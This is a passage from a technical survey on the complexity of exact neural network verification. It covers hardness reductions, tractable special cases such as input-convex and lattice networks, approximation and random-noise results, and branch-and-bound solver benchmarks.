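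PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and is probably larger.

For quantised networks, an input with the required output is itself a short certificate, because its numbers have no more digits than the weights. The hardness proof reuses Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT reduction, whose weights are simple enough for almost any number format. But the sums in this reduction can be as large as the number of clauses, so the number format has to grow slowly with the formula. With the network of width n + 2, a fixed number of bits is enough for NP-hardness, because on 3-SAT formulas all its neurons have the value 0 or 1 and the sums entering them are small.

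The PSPACE-hardness result comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than networks with real arithmetic. Alsmann and colleagues object that the comparison used different specifications, and they attribute the increase in difficulty to the bit-vector formulas. Their table supports this only in part, since quantised networks with bit-vector formulas remain in NP. The increase also requires the bit-width to be written in ordinary digits. A bit-width of one billion takes only ten digits to write, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

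Alsmann and colleagues prove the PSPACE upper bound with an automaton that processes the numbers digit by digit instead of the network layer by layer. It works from the last digit to the first, as in written addition, but for all neurons at once. It guesses at the start which neurons are active, and then stores its position, the carries and some information about rounding. A neuron's carry depends on its weights and number of inputs but not on the bit-width, so each state has a short description even if the numbers have a billion digits.

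Floating-point addition first shifts one number to align it with the other, and the automaton has to store the digits in between. A fixed number of exponent bits limits this shift, for example to 255 places with 8 bits. Without a limit, the method can need exponential memory, and the exact complexity is open.

The three entries for dynamically quantised networks with linear inequalities are the least secure. The proof of membership in NP assumes that a program can round the weights in polynomial time, but 1/3 rounded to a billion binary digits is a billion digits long unless the program compresses it. The proof also relies on a theorem about exact linear programs, but because the network rounds after each operation, it isn't exactly linear even when we know which neurons are active.

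### Many inputs and a narrow first layer

The 2^w algorithm assumes at most w inputs. Without this assumption, even a network with two hidden neurons and one-bit values can be hard to verify. Subset Sum is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the given positive integers a₁, …, a_d add up to exactly T. Let S be the sum of all aᵢxᵢ, where each input xᵢ is 0 or 1. One neuron outputs 1 if S ≥ T, and the other outputs 1 if S ≥ T + 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 exactly when S = T.

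For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and T = 17, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) gives 1, because 3 + 14 = 17. For T = 16, no input gives 1. The two neurons have only four possible states, but deciding whether a particular state can occur means deciding whether some of the numbers add up to T.

A feedforward network differs from the graphs in the previous section because all choices enter at the first layer and determine everything after it. The algorithm for Hamiltonian Cycle, by contrast, makes a few new choices at every bag and can forget vertices it has left behind. A path decomposition of the network does introduce the inputs one at a time, but a verifier must then keep track of the sum each first-layer neuron has received so far. These sums can take exponentially many values if the weights have many digits.

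If the weights are small, the sums take few values and the sweep works. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) uses this for binarised networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or +1. It covers computing SHAP values, which divide the credit for a network's decision among its inputs. This task differs from verification, but the result appears to be the closest published one on width.

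A neuron in a binarised network outputs +1 if the number of its inputs with the right sign reaches a threshold. Marzouk and colleagues convert the network into an equivalent tensor train, described below, in R^w · poly(N) time, where w is the width and R is the largest threshold in the network. Computing SHAP values is therefore in XP when parameterised by width alone, and in FPT when parameterised by width and R together. Limiting the depth alone does not make the problem tractable, because it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

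A similar sweep solves verification. For each first-layer neuron, the verifier counts the inputs with the right sign and stops counting at R. This gives at most (R + 1)^w combinations of counts while it reads the inputs, and at most 2^w states afterwards. For w = 5 and R = 50, these bounds are about 3.5 × 10^8 and 32.

For binarised networks we can remove R from the condition. Each input has a weight of −1 or +1 to every first-layer neuron, so there are at most 2^w types of input, and only the number of inputs of each type with the value +1 matters. Deciding whether a given first-layer state can occur then means solving an integer program with at most 2^w unknowns and w inequalities. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that such programs are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unknowns. Verification is therefore in FPT for the width alone if the input set fixes some inputs and leaves the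 others free. However, the running time grows much faster than 2^w, so this result is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Why the rank method saves nothing

For Hamiltonian Cycle, the matchings connectivity matrix has small rank, which lets an algorithm discard most pairings. The corresponding matrix for one-bit networks has a row for each state of a layer and a column for each choice of later layers. An entry is 1 if those layers map the state to a positive output.

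A single later neuron can test for any one state. With two neurons h₁ and h₂, the four tests are:

| State (h₁, h₂) | max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂) | max(0, h₂ − h₁) | max(0, h₁ − h₂) | max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For w neurons, these tests form an identity matrix with 2^w rows, so its rank is 2^w over every number system. A layer of twenty one-bit neurons has 1,048,576 states and an equal rank, whereas the rank for twenty path ends was only 512. A verifier cannot safely discard a state without checking the later layers, because they may accept only that state.

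Pairings are different because, with four or more ends, no completion fits only one pairing. For example, the completion ab, cd fits both of the other pairings of four ends.

A particular network may still have a small rank in another sense. If its inputs are divided into two groups, its outputs form a matrix with a row for each setting of the first group and a column for each setting of the second, and this matrix may have a small rank. A tensor train is a chain of small matrices, one for each input and selected by that input's value, whose product gives the network's output. Where the chain passes from the first group to the second, its matrices must be at least as large as the rank.

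Once we have a small tensor train, we can add up the outputs over all inputs in polynomial time. If the output is always 0 or 1, the total is positive exactly when some input gives 1, which answers the verification question. Finding the tensor train is the slow step, and the construction of Marzouk and colleagues takes R^w time in the worst case.

### Networks that read their input step by step

The analogy is closer if a network receives new inputs at every layer. Suppose each layer has w one-bit neurons and reads one new input bit. The verifier then follows two possibilities from each reachable state, one for each value of the new bit, which takes 2^w · poly(N) time in total. The number of input bits can be far larger than w, in which case this is much faster than trying every combination of them.

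The base 2 is optimal under pw-SETH, the hypothesis that 3-SAT on formulas of pathwidth pw takes about 2^pw time. To show this, we build a network that goes through the bags of a path decomposition of the formula. It needs pw + 1 neurons to hold the variables of the current bag. When a new variable appears, the network reads it as a new input and stores it in place of a variable that no longer occurs. The variables of each clause occur together in some bag, where the neurons c and r check the clause as before.

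The network has width pw + 3, so a verifier running in (2 − ε)^w · poly(N) time would refute pw-SETH. Unlike the earlier bound for one-bit networks, this one can't be just a bound on the number of inputs restated in terms of width. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* shows that pw-SETH follows from the Set Cover Conjecture as well as from SETH. Nobody knows whether either of these assumptions implies the other.

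A recurrent network applies the same layers at every time step, usually to a new input. With one-bit neurons it is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter. Lampis studies whether k automata with n states each all accept a single short word. Tracking all n^k combinations of states solves the problem, and he proves that n^((1−ε)k) time is possible for some ε > 0 if and only if pw-SETH is false.

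If we store each automaton's state in log₂ n one-bit neurons, a layer has 2^(k·log₂ n) = n^k states, one for each combination of the automata's states. The bound on state enumeration for this problem is therefore equivalent to the bounds for Independent Set and Dominating Set on graphs of small pathwidth, meaning that a faster algorithm for any one of these three problems would give faster algorithms for the other two.

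Recurrence alone does not produce this match. The repeated networks that Bournez and colleagues study in *Iterated Narrow Networks* receive no input after their initial state, so all choices again come at the start. Their neurons also hold exact rational numbers. With exact numbers, reachability is undecidable at width 4, whereas one-bit neurons would allow only 16 states, and a verifier could follow all of them until they repeat.

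### Training quantised networks

Training resembles the graph problems more closely than verification does, because a training algorithm has to choose weights and biases at every layer. Ganian and colleagues study networks whose inputs, weights, biases and activations all come from a set of q integers. Given a network architecture, the problem is to find weights and biases that give the wrong output on at most a specified number of training examples.

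Small width alone does not make this problem easy. It is NP-hard for one-bit values even with no hidden layer, only one output neuron and no permitted error. The proof of this uses many inputs. With only two inputs, the problem is still NP-hard for one hidden layer and three training examples, but the hidden layer and the output are then large.

Ganian and colleagues obtain fixed-parameter algorithms by limiting three quantities together: the number of inputs, the width, and either the number of outputs or the number of permitted errors. They also show that the treewidth can replace the width. The treewidth can be much smaller than the width if large and small layers alternate. In one of their examples, the widest hidden layer has eight neurons but the treewidth is 2, and it stays 2 however many neurons that layer has.

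Their algorithm uses dynamic programming over the bags of a tree decomposition. For each bag, it stores the neurons' biases, the weights between them, and two sums per neuron for every possible network input: the sum the neuron has received so far and the sum it has yet to receive from the rest of the network. As in Subset Sum, the difficulty is that these sums could become very large.

Ganian and colleagues solve this with a lemma that Ernst Steinitz proved in 1913. It implies that short vectors that add up to 0 can always be ordered so that every partial sum stays short. Each neuron that feeds into a given neuron contributes a vector, with one entry for each network input. If there are very many of these vectors, some partial sum must occur more than once, so the vectors between two occurrences add up to 0. The algorithm can then assume their weights are 0, because this does not change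 the output.

So if the training problem has a solution without errors, it has one in which each neuron has a bounded number of non-zero incoming weights. The bound is large, at about 2.4 million for two one-bit inputs, but it does not depend on the size of the network. Verification can't use this method because the weights are fixed, so none of them can be set to 0.

For α inputs and treewidth tw, the running time is linear in the number of neurons but has a factor of q^(O(tw² + tw·q^(O(α)))). (The paper's final formula omits tw², but its count of table entries includes it.) No matching lower bound is known, so no exact base is known for training, unlike for graph problems. Ganian and colleagues also leave open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when only the numbers of inputs and outputs are small.

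## Which restrictions make exact verification tractable?

Exact verification takes polynomial time if the network has width 1, if the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed, or if the number of unstable neurons is fixed. One-bit activations also help if the network is narrow. Other tractable cases involve an easier question or a network with a special form.

### Injectivity of a single layer

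A layer is injective if its outputs determine its inputs, which matters for running a network backwards. Near an input x, the outputs give w·x for each active neuron with weight vector w, and nothing about the inactive ones. So they determine x only if the active neurons' weight vectors span the d-dimensional input space. Puthawala and colleagues proved in 2022 that a layer without biases is injective exactly when this spanning condition holds in every linear region.

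In 2024 Froese and colleagues gave an algorithm that searches for a region where it fails. The algorithm keeps a list of neurons that it assumes to be active, which restricts the inputs to a cone. It starts with an empty list and repeats these steps:

1. If the listed weight vectors span the input space, or the cone contains only the origin, abandon this branch.
2. Ignore every other neuron whose weight vector is a combination of the listed ones. Use a linear program to look for an input in the cone at which all remaining neurons are inactive. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
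3. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron is active at every point of the cone. Pick at most d + 1 neurons for which this is still true, and try adding each of them to the list.

Step 3 is possible because of Helly's theorem (1923). If finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no common point, then some d + 1 of them have no common point. Here the convex sets are the parts of the cone where each neuron is inactive. Linear programming duality finds the corresponding d + 1 neurons in polynomial time. Each added neuron contributes a new dimension, so the search is at most d levels deep and takes (d + 1)^d · poly(N) time.

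A layer with two-dimensional input and weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) has at least one active neuron at every input, so the search tries all three neurons. With the first neuron on the list, it finds the input (2, −1), where the other two are inactive. The layer is not injective, because (2, −1) and (2, −1.5) both give the output (2, 0, 0). If we add the three opposite vectors, every branch ends without finding such an input, and the layer is injective. With two-dimensional input, the search never has more than nine branches, even for a layer of a million neurons.

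Froese and colleagues set all biases to 0 and say this loses no generality, but biases can change the answer. The neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x) together determine x. With biases of −1, they become max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), which are both 0 from −1 to 1 and so don't determine x there. The search still works with biases, because each neuron is inactive on a half-space.

Deciding injectivity remains coNP-complete even if every neuron has at most two non-zero weights. For m neurons, no algorithm decides it in 2^(o(m+d)) time under ETH, or in 2^((m+d)^(1−δ)) time for any constant δ > 0 under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent must grow like d·log d, as it does in their algorithm.

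### Why more layers break the search

In a second hidden layer, the inputs on which a neuron is inactive need not form a convex set, so Helly's theorem no longer applies. The second layer also has to be injective only on the values that the first layer can produce. Froese and colleagues proved in 2026 that a three-layer network can encode a positivity question, which makes deciding injectivity W[1]-hard in d.

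The same paper says that the (d + 1)^d algorithm covers all networks with one hidden layer. This claim seems too broad, because the 2024 proof only covers layers whose neurons are the outputs. If an output layer adds neurons together, the problem is already W[1]-hard. The following proof uses the paper's network for Lipschitz constants, but is not from the literature.

That network, h(x, y), has bounded output. As shown earlier, its slope in the direction of y reaches 8T² if the graph has a clique and is at most 8T² − 8 otherwise, where T depends only on k. Consider the network that outputs x and

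(8T² − 4)·y − h(x, y).

Without a clique, the last output always increases with y, so the outputs determine both x and y. With a clique, for some x, the last output decreases over part of the range of y. Since h is bounded, the last output goes to −∞ at one end of that range and +∞ at the other, so two different values of y give the same last output. The new network has k + 1 inputs and one hidden layer.

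### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer. Its output is a convex function of the input, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying max(0, t) both preserve convexity.

Froese and colleagues use this to compute two versions of the Lipschitz constant, which differ in how they measure a change in the input. The L₁ version adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, so the constant is the largest absolute slope in any one coordinate. The L∞ version uses only the largest absolute change in any coordinate, so the constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes over all coordinates.

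A deep network can have exponentially many regions and slopes, but Christoph Hertrich and Georg Loho showed that for input-convex networks the convex hull of the slopes has a short description. For a ReLU network, this description has one variable u per neuron, representing the rate at which the output grows with the neuron's input. In the last hidden layer, u lies between 0 and the neuron's output weight. In earlier layers, it lies between 0 and the weighted sum of the next layer's variables. The slope is the sum of the first layer's weight vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's u. An inactive neuron has u = 0, and an active one has the largest allowed value. Values in between only add points inside the convex hull.

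A linear program can maximise any linear function over this set. For the L₁ constant, it is enough to maximise and minimise each of the d coordinates, which takes 2d linear programs and therefore polynomial time. For the L∞ constant, the algorithm tries every combination of signs for the coordinates, which takes 2^d linear programs. With ten inputs, that is 20 linear programs for L₁ and 1,024 for L∞. As a small example, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − 3x₂) has the slopes (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −3) and (2, −2), so its L₁ constant is 3 and its L∞ constant is 4.

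Froese and colleagues do not discuss how convexity affects checking a threshold c. The answers below follow from standard facts about convex functions and two reductions derived here.

| Property of a convex network f | Time needed |
|---|---|
| f ≥ c on a polyhedron | polynomial |
| f ≤ c on all inputs | polynomial |
| f ≤ c on a box | 2^d · poly(N) |
| f ≤ c on a bounded polyhedron | N^(O(d)), and W[1]-hard in d |

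We can check f ≥ c with a single linear program that minimises the output. The program has a variable for each neuron's output, which must be at least 0 and at least the neuron's input. Because the later weights are non-negative, making these variables as small as possible gives the true minimum. Checking f ≤ c on all inputs is also easy, because a convex function that is bounded above everywhere is constant. We only need to check that the L₁ constant is 0 and evaluate f once.

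On a box, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, so an input-convex network can be verified exactly by evaluating it at all 2^d corners. This is essentially optimal if satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2^n time. To reduce satisfiability to verification, take a formula with n variables and m clauses. For each clause with literals q₁, …, q_r, add the terms max(0, qᵢ − q₁ − … − qᵢ₋₁) for all i. At a corner of the cube [0,1]^n, a term is 1 if qᵢ is the first true literal and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding these sums over all clauses gives an input-convex network with one hidden layer that counts the true clauses at each corner. Its output stays at or below m − 1 on the whole cube exactly when the formula has no solution.

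On a bounded polyhedron, we can again check every corner, but there may be far more than 2^d of them. To prove W[1]-hardness, we use two inputs x and y for each of the k colours in Multicolored Clique and restrict them to the polygon with corners (1, 1), (2, 4), …, (n, n²). The corner (i, i²) stands for vertex i of that colour. For each edge between vertex i of colour r and vertex j of colour c, add the neuron

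max(0, 1 − (i² − 2i·x_r + y_r) − (j² − 2j·x_c + y_c)).

At the corners (s, s²) and (t, t²), the two brackets equal (s − i)² and (t − j)², so the neuron outputs 1 if these corners represent the ends of the edge and 0 otherwise. The network's maximum is therefore k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph has a clique. Since d = 2k, this also rules out ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time under ETH or the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

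Classifiers raise another problem because they compare scores, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Every bias-free network with one hidden layer is the difference of two input-convex networks, so deciding whether one convex score ever exceeds another is as hard as zonotope containment.

### Two-level lattice networks

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies networks that compute n affine functions of the input, take the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and output the largest of the M minima. These networks can have many layers, because a ReLU network can compute minima and maxima by repeated comparisons, but their linear regions are easy to list.

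The points where two affine functions are equal form a hyperplane. The n functions give n(n − 1)/2 of these hyperplanes, and within each cell between them the order of all n functions is fixed. The same function is therefore the smallest in each group throughout the cell, and the same group has the largest minimum. In max(min(x, 2 − x), 0), for example, the functions x, 2 − x and 0 cross at 0, 1 and 2. Between 0 and 1 their order is 0 < x < 2 − x, so the output is x.

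The verifier lists the cells and solves one linear program for each combination of cell and output inequality. For a network with one output and q inequalities, Ferlez and Shoukry bound the running time by q · O(d · M · n^(2d+3)/d!) multiplied by the time needed to solve a linear program with about n² constraints. For fixed d, this bound is polynomial in the size of the network, whatever its depth.

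The experiments used random networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 affine functions, 20 of each size. With 64 functions there are 2,016 lines and at most about two million cells. The time to list the cells grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. The experiments also used the networks as controllers and checked whether a system that starts in a given set is still there after the next step. No network passed this check, so the program usually stopped early, and its running times are weak evidence of how long a proof would take.

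Checking f ≤ c is much easier than the bound suggests. f exceeds c at some input exactly when all functions in some group exceed c at that input. One linear program per group can check this, and the total time is polynomial even if the input dimension d is unlimited.

Checking f ≥ c is W[1]-hard in d, by the following reduction, which does not come from the paper. Use one input per colour, restricted to the interval from 0 to the number of vertices of that colour, and let the interval from v − 1 to v stand for vertex v. For each pair of vertices u and v that have different colours r and c and are not joined, add the group

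min(x_r − u + 1, u − x_r, x_c − v + 1, v − x_c).

This is at least 0 exactly when the inputs represent that pair. The network's output is therefore at least 0 on the whole box if there is no clique, and negative somewhere if there is one. An exponent proportional to d is unavoidable for this question under ETH or the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

Converting an ordinary network to lattice form can make it much larger, because the lattice network needs every affine function that the original computes on some region, and some deep networks compute exponentially many. Even a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have 5,051 regions, each with its own affine function, which would give about 12.8 million lines. However, Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a lattice network stores each affine function only once, even if it applies on many separate regions.

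### Sparse connections and structured integer programs

If each hidden neuron has only one incoming connection, the network computes a sum of functions of single inputs. Each path through the network behaves like a network of width 1, so when the input set is a box, we can optimize each input separately. Verification over a general polyhedron is still coNP-hard, because the earlier reduction that moves the clauses into the input set uses only neurons of this form.

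Verification is hard on any input set that contains an open set, even if each neuron has only two connections, because the Positive Cut network of Froese and colleagues uses only neurons of the form max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). Their clique network with biases also needs at most two connections per neuron, so limiting neurons to two connections does not help when there are few inputs.

Small treewidth does not make exact verification tractable either. Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is hard at width 4, and such networks have pathwidth, and therefore treewidth, at most 7. The following reduction from Subset Sum, which is not from the literature, shows that small treewidth is not enough even with only one hidden layer.

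Given positive integers a₁, …, a_n and a target b, let the inputs x₁, …, x_n be running totals, with x₀ = 0. For each i, the network uses four neurons to compute the distance from xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ to the nearer of 0 and aᵢ. Its output g is the sum of these distances and |x_n − b|. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 17, the inputs (3, 3, 3, 17) represent selecting 3 and 14, so g = 0. If no selection adds up to b, replacing each difference xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ by the nearer of 0 and aᵢ gives an integer total that differs from b by at least 1. By the triangle inequality, g is at least as large as that difference, so g ≥ 1 for every input.

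The network 1/2 − g is therefore positive somewhere exactly when Subset Sum has a solution. Each neuron has at most two incoming connections. Bags containing xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, one neuron and the output form a path decomposition, so the pathwidth is at most 3. Because the proof needs biases with many digits, it leaves open whether verification is easier when the pathwidth, weights and biases are all small. No published exact algorithm seems to exploit small treewidth or sparse connections in real-valued networks.

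Many exact verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies this method to power systems, notes that such a program needs one binary variable per ReLU neuron and that the weight matrices are usually dense. It proposes removing connections and retraining, and reports that slightly larger networks can keep the required accuracy. Removing connections can make the programs easier to solve in practice but does not guarantee a better worst-case running time.

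A matrix is totally unimodular if each of its square submatrices has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Linear programming solves an integer program if its constraint matrix is totally unimodular and its bounds are integers. The first-layer weights of the Positive Cut network form a totally unimodular matrix, yet verifying the network is coNP-hard. For total unimodularity to make verification tractable, it would have to extend to the constraints that link each neuron to its binary variable. The Subset Sum network shows that a path-like constraint matrix is not enough on its own to make verification tractable if the numbers in the program may be large.

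### Do trained networks meet these conditions?

Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so a designer who wants an input-convex network has to impose the condition, which limits what the network can learn. The inputs on which a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex set, so a network that accepts exactly these inputs cannot accept two separate groups and reject everything between them. Lattice form is also a design choice. It is most plausible for controllers with few inputs, but Ferlez and Shoukry tested random networks, not trained ones.

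The injectivity search applies to any trained layer, but d is then the number of inputs to that layer. For 100 inputs, (d + 1)^d is more than 10^200. If the search finds that every layer is injective, the whole network is injective too. But a network can be injective even if some of its layers are not, so this test can miss injective networks.

Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that real data with many input dimensions lie near a set of much lower dimension, but this helps a verifier only if the specification restricts the inputs to such a set. The number of unstable neurons depends on the specification as well as on training, because fewer neurons can change state when the input set is smaller. A network has to be designed with one-bit activations from the start. A network of width 1 is too simple for most tasks.

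Removing connections is easy to combine with training but has the weakest theoretical support of these restrictions. Froese and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of linear regions small, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest special architectures, or training methods that guarantee efficient verification.

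## Do approximate answers, random noise or practical solvers escape the bounds?

The lower bounds so far concern exact answers for the hardest networks. Three facts suggest possible ways around them. An engineer may accept a rough estimate of a network's largest output, a trained network is unlikely to have the carefully chosen weights used in a reduction, and existing verifiers settle many questions about networks with millions of weights.

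### Estimating the largest output

Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension d for networks with ℓ layers. Even an estimate that may be a million times too small is therefore hard to compute in general, because it must be positive whenever the maximum is and so reveals whether the maximum is positive.

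In the clique network, the output bias determines how accurate an approximation must be to detect a clique. With three colours and no output bias, the maximum is 6 if there is a clique and at most 5 otherwise, so an algorithm has to be accurate to within a factor of 1.2 to tell the two cases apart. With an output bias of −5, the maximum is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise, so an approximation to within any factor is enough.

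Additive errors do not depend on the bias, so hardness results about them are more informative. In the standard reduction from 3-SAT, the maximum is 1/2 if the formula has a solution and at most −1/2 if it has none. The gap between the two cases stays at 1 however large the formula is. To make this gap grow, we need formulas that are far from having a solution. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas with a solution from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

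Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns these formulas into networks with one hidden layer and four neurons per clause. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network adds

⅔·[max(0, q₁ − ½) + max(0, q₂ − ½) + max(0, q₃ − ½)] − max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 1)/3).

If one literal is 1 and the others are 0, this gives 1/3 − 0. Two true literals give 2/3 − 1/3, and three give 1 − 2/3. A true clause therefore contributes 1/3, and a false one contributes 0.

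Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger output than inputs of 0 and 1. The output equals (m − g)/3, where m is the number of clauses and g is the sum from the standard reduction, except that each variable's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1 is counted once for every occurrence of the variable. If rounding an input leaves u clauses false, the earlier rounding argument applies to each of those clauses separately, so g ≥ u. The maximum output is therefore (m − u*)/3, where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false.

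For 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 in Håstad's other case. A polynomial-time algorithm that always estimated the maximum with an error below 10 would therefore prove P = NP.

The same gap applies to the width-3 network of Bournez and colleagues that counts false clauses. Its minimum output over valid encodings is either 0 or at least m/10. At width 4, approximating the minimum remains hard when the inputs can take any values between 0 and 1. These arguments rule out polynomial-time algorithms but do not by themselves give an exponent for the running time.

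### Where approximation helps

The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate within any factor once a network has three layers. The earlier construction applies one more max(0, ·) to the clique network, which makes the Lipschitz constant 0 if there is no clique and positive otherwise. Any such approximation must therefore distinguish the two cases. Froese and colleagues give the level of hardness in d as W[ℓ−1] in their abstract but as W[ℓ−2] in their introduction. The argument here supports only W[ℓ−2], because the extra max takes up one of the layers.

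The Lipschitz constant is easier to approximate for networks with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, where it equals the distance from the origin to the furthest point of a zonotope. Computing this distance exactly is W[1]-hard in d, but Froese and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that approximates it in FPT time, and they credit Cao and colleagues with a deterministic one.

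A simpler method, not taken from their paper, shows why this is possible for Euclidean distance. A zonotope's extent in a given direction is easy to compute from its generators. In the plane, we can try 36 directions, 10 degrees apart. One of them lies within 5 degrees of the direction of the furthest point, and the zonotope's extent in that direction is at least cos 5° ≈ 0.996 times the full distance. The error is therefore below 0.4% for any number of generators. In higher dimensions, the number of directions needed depends on d and the accuracy but not on the size of the network.

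This method fails for positivity, where the output is the difference between the extents of two zonotopes. We can estimate each extent to within 1%, but their difference may be much smaller than 1% of either, so the estimates may not be enough to determine its sign.

### Adding noise to every weight

A worst-case network might be hard to verify only because of the precise values of its weights, in which case small random changes would make it easy. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose the instance, adding random noise to it, and averaging the running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this approach in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

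In Soltanalian's version, every weight and bias q becomes q + σZ, where each Z is an independent standard Gaussian and σ is the noise level. The result is rounded to a fixed number B of binary places and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the output threshold stay the same. The verifier must still answer correctly for every perturbed network, but its running time is averaged over the noise.

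The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. It does not depend on ETH. Under this assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ on every network the adversary might choose. The theorem already holds at σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, at most three connections into each hidden neuron, and original weights and biases between −1 and 1.

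The proof uses the four-neuron network and sets the threshold at 19m/60. The original maximum is either 20m/60 or at most 18m/60, so it is at least m/60 ≈ 0.017m away from the threshold. The noise changes at most 14m + 4 numbers. Changing one of them changes the output by at most a constant times the size of that change. The constant is 2 for a weight entering a hidden neuron, for example, and the constants add up to at most 23m. Since the average size of σZ is about 0.0004, the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Large deviations from this average are rare enough that the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the smallest formulas in the proof, with 64 clauses.

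A fast verifier would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The algorithm builds the network, adds the noise and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. It fails only if the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time, or imperfect sampling of the noise affects the result. The probabilities of these events add up to far less than 1/3.

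This treatment would not work for the standard reduction, because the reduction's margin stays constant while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of neurons. Soltanalian illustrates the difference with copies of a small network. When every copy contributed to the margin, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time was about 0.0011 for both one copy and 128 copies. When only one copy contributed, that level fell to about 0.0000085 for 128 copies.

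The theorem does not settle how hard trained networks are to verify, because training may produce larger margins or fewer unstable neurons, and the adversary in the theorem has no such restriction. It also does not cover networks with few inputs, since the number of inputs grows with the formula. The clique network cannot fill this gap in the same way, because for a fixed number of colours its maximum changes by only 1 however large the graph is. The noise is also small. In a numerical test, the correct answer for 128 copies together usually survived at σ = 0.042, but at σ = 0.063 the noise shifted the outputs too far in one direction.

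The paper is a single-author technical report. Soltanalian acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, but readers can check the central inequality by hand with the rounding argument above. Soltanalian notes that a network for Max Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, would give a similar result.

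### How solvers avoid most of the search

The best current verifiers use branch and bound (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025, *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*). The verifier first computes a quick bound on the output. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It then computes a new bound for each, which is usually tighter because fewer neurons can change state. A branch ends when its bound rules out a forbidden output, and the search ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample. With k unstable neurons, the search tree is at most k levels deep.

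The network max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 1 from the first section is a small example. For inputs from 0 to 2, interval bounds could not exclude a positive output. The first neuron outputs x throughout this range, so only the second is unstable. Splitting it gives the function x − 1 for x ≤ 1 and 1 − x for x ≥ 1. Neither exceeds 0, so one split completes the proof. If the inputs run from 0 to 0.9, the second neuron is always inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

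Shrinking the input set can only reduce the number of unstable neurons, so checking tiny changes to one photograph can be easy even for a large network. If the network has few inputs, a verifier can also split the input set into smaller boxes.

The order of the splits also affects running time. Davis et al. (2026) studied lookahead, in which a verifier tests possible splits before choosing one, and found that it consistently sped up two existing verifiers.

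### What solvers achieve

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same questions and equally priced hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The time limits for all questions in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so the limits per question were short, such as 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for some image classifiers and 116 seconds for the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Some questions about the aircraft networks originally took days.

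The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network is an image classifier, and some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Conversely, the program ReluSplitter makes questions harder by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes.

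The share of questions left undecided varies greatly. Kaulen, König and Hoos ran α,β-CROWN with a fixed time limit per question on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Undecided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv Small | 980 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Conv Big | 929 | 11 | 1.2% |
| ResNet 2B | 703 | 84 | 12% |
| 8×100 | 947 | 180 | 19% |
| Marabou | 500 | 307 | 61% |

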